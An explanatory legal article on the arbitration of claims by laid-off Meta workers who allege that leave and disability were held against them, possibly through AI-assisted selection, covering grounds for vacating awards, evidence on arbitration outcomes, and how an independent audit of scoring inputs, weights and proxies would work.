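The Federal Arbitration Act lets a court set aside an arbitrator's award only on a few grounds, such as fraud, evident bias, refusal to hear important evidence, or the arbitrator exceeding their powers. An ordinary legal mistake is not one of these grounds. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the two sides cannot add grounds by agreement.

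Suppose an arbitrator rejects a California worker's leave claim because she can't prove that Meta meant to punish her, even though the Ninth Circuit doesn't require that proof. An appeals court would probably reverse a trial judge who made this mistake, but a federal court would normally have to let the arbitrator's decision stand. California's state courts have slightly more room to correct legal errors in discrimination cases. Meta would also have little chance of overturning a mistaken award against it.

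Another dispute involving Meta shows the kind of argument people use to challenge an arbitrator. Fortune (2026) reports that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive who wrote a critical memoir about the company, sued in June over an arbitration order that barred her from speaking about Meta or promoting the book. Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arb. Award and Motion for P.I* (2026) argues that the order violates the First Amendment and so exceeds the arbitrator's authority. A worker who thinks an arbitrator misjudged her performance rating has no comparable argument.

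### Does arbitration favor employers?

Wiessner writes that companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper than court, while worker advocates say it often favors employers and discourages people from bringing claims. There is good evidence that arbitration is faster, and some evidence that it favors employers.

In *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011), Alexander Colvin examined 3,945 cases that the American Arbitration Association closed between 2003 and 2007. Cases that ended in an award took about a year on average, substantially less than in court. Employees won 21.4% of the 1,213 cases decided after a hearing, a lower rate than other researchers had found for trials. The median award to those who won was $36,500.

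Colvin also found that employees did worse against employers with several cases, and worse still when the same arbitrator had handled more than one case for that employer. One explanation is that arbitrators favor companies that might hire them again. Others are that large employers can afford better lawyers and that they may settle the strongest claims, leaving mostly weak ones to reach a hearing.

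The study is old, and most of the employees in it earned less than $100,000 a year. Meta's engineers have larger losses, so they can attract good lawyers more easily. Their three law firms are also bringing 26 cases at once, so an arbitrator might hope for repeat business from them as well as from Meta.

Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer outside the case, told Black in July that the deck was "heavily stacked" against the workers. He still called filing in San Francisco a shrewd move, because he considers the federal court there relatively friendly to employees. The article quotes him as saying that arbitrators tend to be biased "against" repeat players like Meta, but the context suggests he meant that they tend to favor them. He expected the cases to end confidentially and have little effect as precedent, even if the workers won.

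Arbitration fees give the workers little leverage over Meta. The association normally makes an employer that requires arbitration pay nearly all the fees, and the National Law Review notes that the association can stop handling a case if fees go unpaid. These rules have put pressure on companies facing thousands of claims. But if each of the 26 cases cost $70,000 in fees, Meta would owe about $1.8 million, which it can easily afford.

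Markovitz and Webber have good reason to doubt that the arbitrations will change the law or help many other workers, but their reasons are less relevant to whether an individual plaintiff can win. The engineer whose manager allegedly cited "broken time," for example, needs his own review and his manager's testimony much more than a public trial.

### What the proposed audit would do

The workers' claims about software are harder to prove with testimony, so they want an independent audit. Judge Orrick said in August that they could ask for one in arbitration, according to Miller. An arbitrator might instead give the data to an expert witness for each side, but the analysis would be much the same.

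Under the proposal Finet quotes, the auditor would begin with the inputs, weights and outputs of the selection process. A weight is how much an input counts toward a score. Suppose a formula gives 50% of the weight to a manager's rating, 30% to output and 20% to AI token usage, each on a scale of 100. Ben, the invented engineer who was on leave for 12 of 26 weeks, gets 80 for his rating and 54 for each of the other two, for a total score of 67. If he had worked at the same pace for the whole period, he would have got 100 for both output and token usage, and his total would have been 90.

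His leave therefore lowered his score by 23 points. If output and token usage had counted for only 5% each, it would have lowered his score by less than 5 points. An auditor who knew the inputs but not the weights couldn't tell whether his leave made much difference.

The auditor would then check whether leave status, accommodation status or a proxy for either was among the inputs. A proxy would be harder to spot than a column labeled "on leave" because almost any measure of activity falls during an absence. The number of weeks without a code commit, for example, would identify most engineers on long leave, even if the formula's designer meant only to measure output.

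Finally, the auditor would recompute the scores without the effect of leave or accommodations and identify any plaintiff whose selection was no longer justified. This requires data on colleagues as well as plaintiffs, because Ben's corrected score of 90 matters only if Meta kept people in his unit who scored lower.

| Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Nobody used a computed score | Meta's account of the selection is probably right, though managers' ratings could still have penalized leave |
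| Leave or accommodation status was an input | Strong evidence for the leave and disability claims, and a contradiction of Meta's sworn account |
| A proxy was an input, and correcting it moves the worker above colleagues Meta kept | The worker's absence probably cost them the job, whether or not anyone intended this |
| A proxy was an input, but the worker still ranks near the bottom after the correction | Meta may have counted leave unlawfully, but it could argue that it would have laid the worker off anyway |

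The two sides would probably disagree about how to make the correction. Suppose Ben averaged 10 units a week before his leave, then worked only the last six weeks of the period and produced 5 a week while learning a new coding tool. Dividing his output by the weeks he worked would put him below Carl, who produced 6 a week, but using his earlier average would put him well above Carl. An auditor could honestly report either result, so the arbitrator should settle the method before anyone sees the scores.

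Correcting a score for missing accommodations is even harder. To recompute the score of Dana, whose illness slows her down at work, an auditor would have to guess how much she would have produced with help she never received.

### What an audit could miss

The audit would work best if Meta had used a formula, and less well if a director had asked Metamate, Meta's AI assistant, to compare two engineers. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and Meta may have updated the model since the spring. The auditor would need the original question and answer. Without them, the auditor could repeat the question many times with and without the gap in Ben's work history, but this would show how the assistant tends to respond, not the answer the director received.

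If Linh Doan's sworn account is right and people made every choice, there may be no scores to recompute. An auditor could still check whether the stated criteria produce the actual list. Suppose a director says she chose the three lowest-rated engineers at one job level. If she kept an engineer at that level with a lower rating than one she laid off, something else must have influenced her. But a director who picks her criterion afterward can probably justify almost any name, so records made before the selection are much more useful than later explanations.

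In the example above, the auditor corrected Ben's output and token usage but left his manager's rating at 80. If the manager had lowered it from 95 because Ben was away, the corrected score would still penalize him for his leave. An auditor could look for a pattern of ratings that fell after leave, but might need to question the manager to learn why a particular rating fell.

Some decisions may have left no record. A vice president could have dropped someone from a team after a director described that person as "never around" in a phone call. Analysis of Meta's data would not uncover that conversation, so the vice president or the director would have to describe it.

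Missing records could hurt Meta too. Companies must preserve relevant evidence once they expect a legal dispute, and California requires employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years. The workers had asked Orrick to order Meta to preserve all its data, as Manatt reports, but he denied the motion containing that request. If Meta destroyed records it had a duty to keep, an arbitrator could infer that the records would have helped the workers, but would have less reason to do so if the records had never existed.

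### The records that would matter most

Starr, in *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims*, argues that the lawsuit offers lessons for plaintiffs about which evidence to preserve. The 26 workers can use whatever reviews, messages and leave approvals they kept, but they lost access to Meta's systems on the day they received their notices. They will have to get most of the following from Meta:

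| Record | What it could reveal | Claims it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking lists and dated drafts of the layoff list | When each name appeared, and whether this was before or after someone learned of a leave or pregnancy | Intentional discrimination; leave; Meta's defense that it would have chosen the person anyway |
| Rating histories and reviewers' notes | Whether a rating fell because of an absence | Leave; disability |
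| Tool and dashboard logs | Whether anyone making selections used AI or looked at adoption scores | Disparate impact; state rules on automated decisions |
| Managers' messages | What managers knew, and what they said about people's absences | Intentional discrimination; retaliation; interference with leave |
| Accommodation requests and replies | What help a worker asked for, and what Meta offered | Failure to accommodate |
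| Layoff rates by leave status, sex and disability within each unit | Whether some groups lost their jobs more often than comparable colleagues | Disparate impact; supporting evidence for leave claims |

Rating histories are probably the most useful of these for the group as a whole, since a worker whose rating fell because of leave would not need to prove anything about AI. Tool logs matter most to the case's best-known allegation, that Meta used AI to choose workers for layoff. They could also weaken that allegation the most, because complete logs showing that nobody involved in the selection had opened an AI tool or dashboard would support much of Doan's account.

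Some workers may already have part of the comparison data. When a company offers severance in a group layoff in return for a waiver of age-discrimination claims, federal law requires it to give workers aged 40 or over the job titles and ages of the people it selected and the people it kept in their decisional unit. The lists don't mention leave, but someone who knows the team could often identify the people on them and remember who had taken leave.

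The workers' lawyers may also get help from their public appeal for witnesses. A leader who chose names, a human resources employee who handled the lists, or an engineer who built the dashboards could tell the lawyers which records to request. Such a witness might also know about decisions that nobody wrote down.

Potential witnesses who signed severance agreements promising not to disparage Meta may hesitate to come forward. Wynn-Williams had signed one, according to Fortune, and others may fear a dispute like hers. Such an agreement generally cannot stop someone from testifying when an arbitrator summons them, but it could discourage them from contacting the lawyers.

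Legal ethics rules also generally bar the workers' lawyers from privately questioning current Meta leaders about their own selection decisions without the consent of Meta's lawyers. Former managers are easier to approach. Some of the roughly 8,000 people laid off in May had presumably rated their teams a few months earlier and could explain how they treated time on leave in those ratings.
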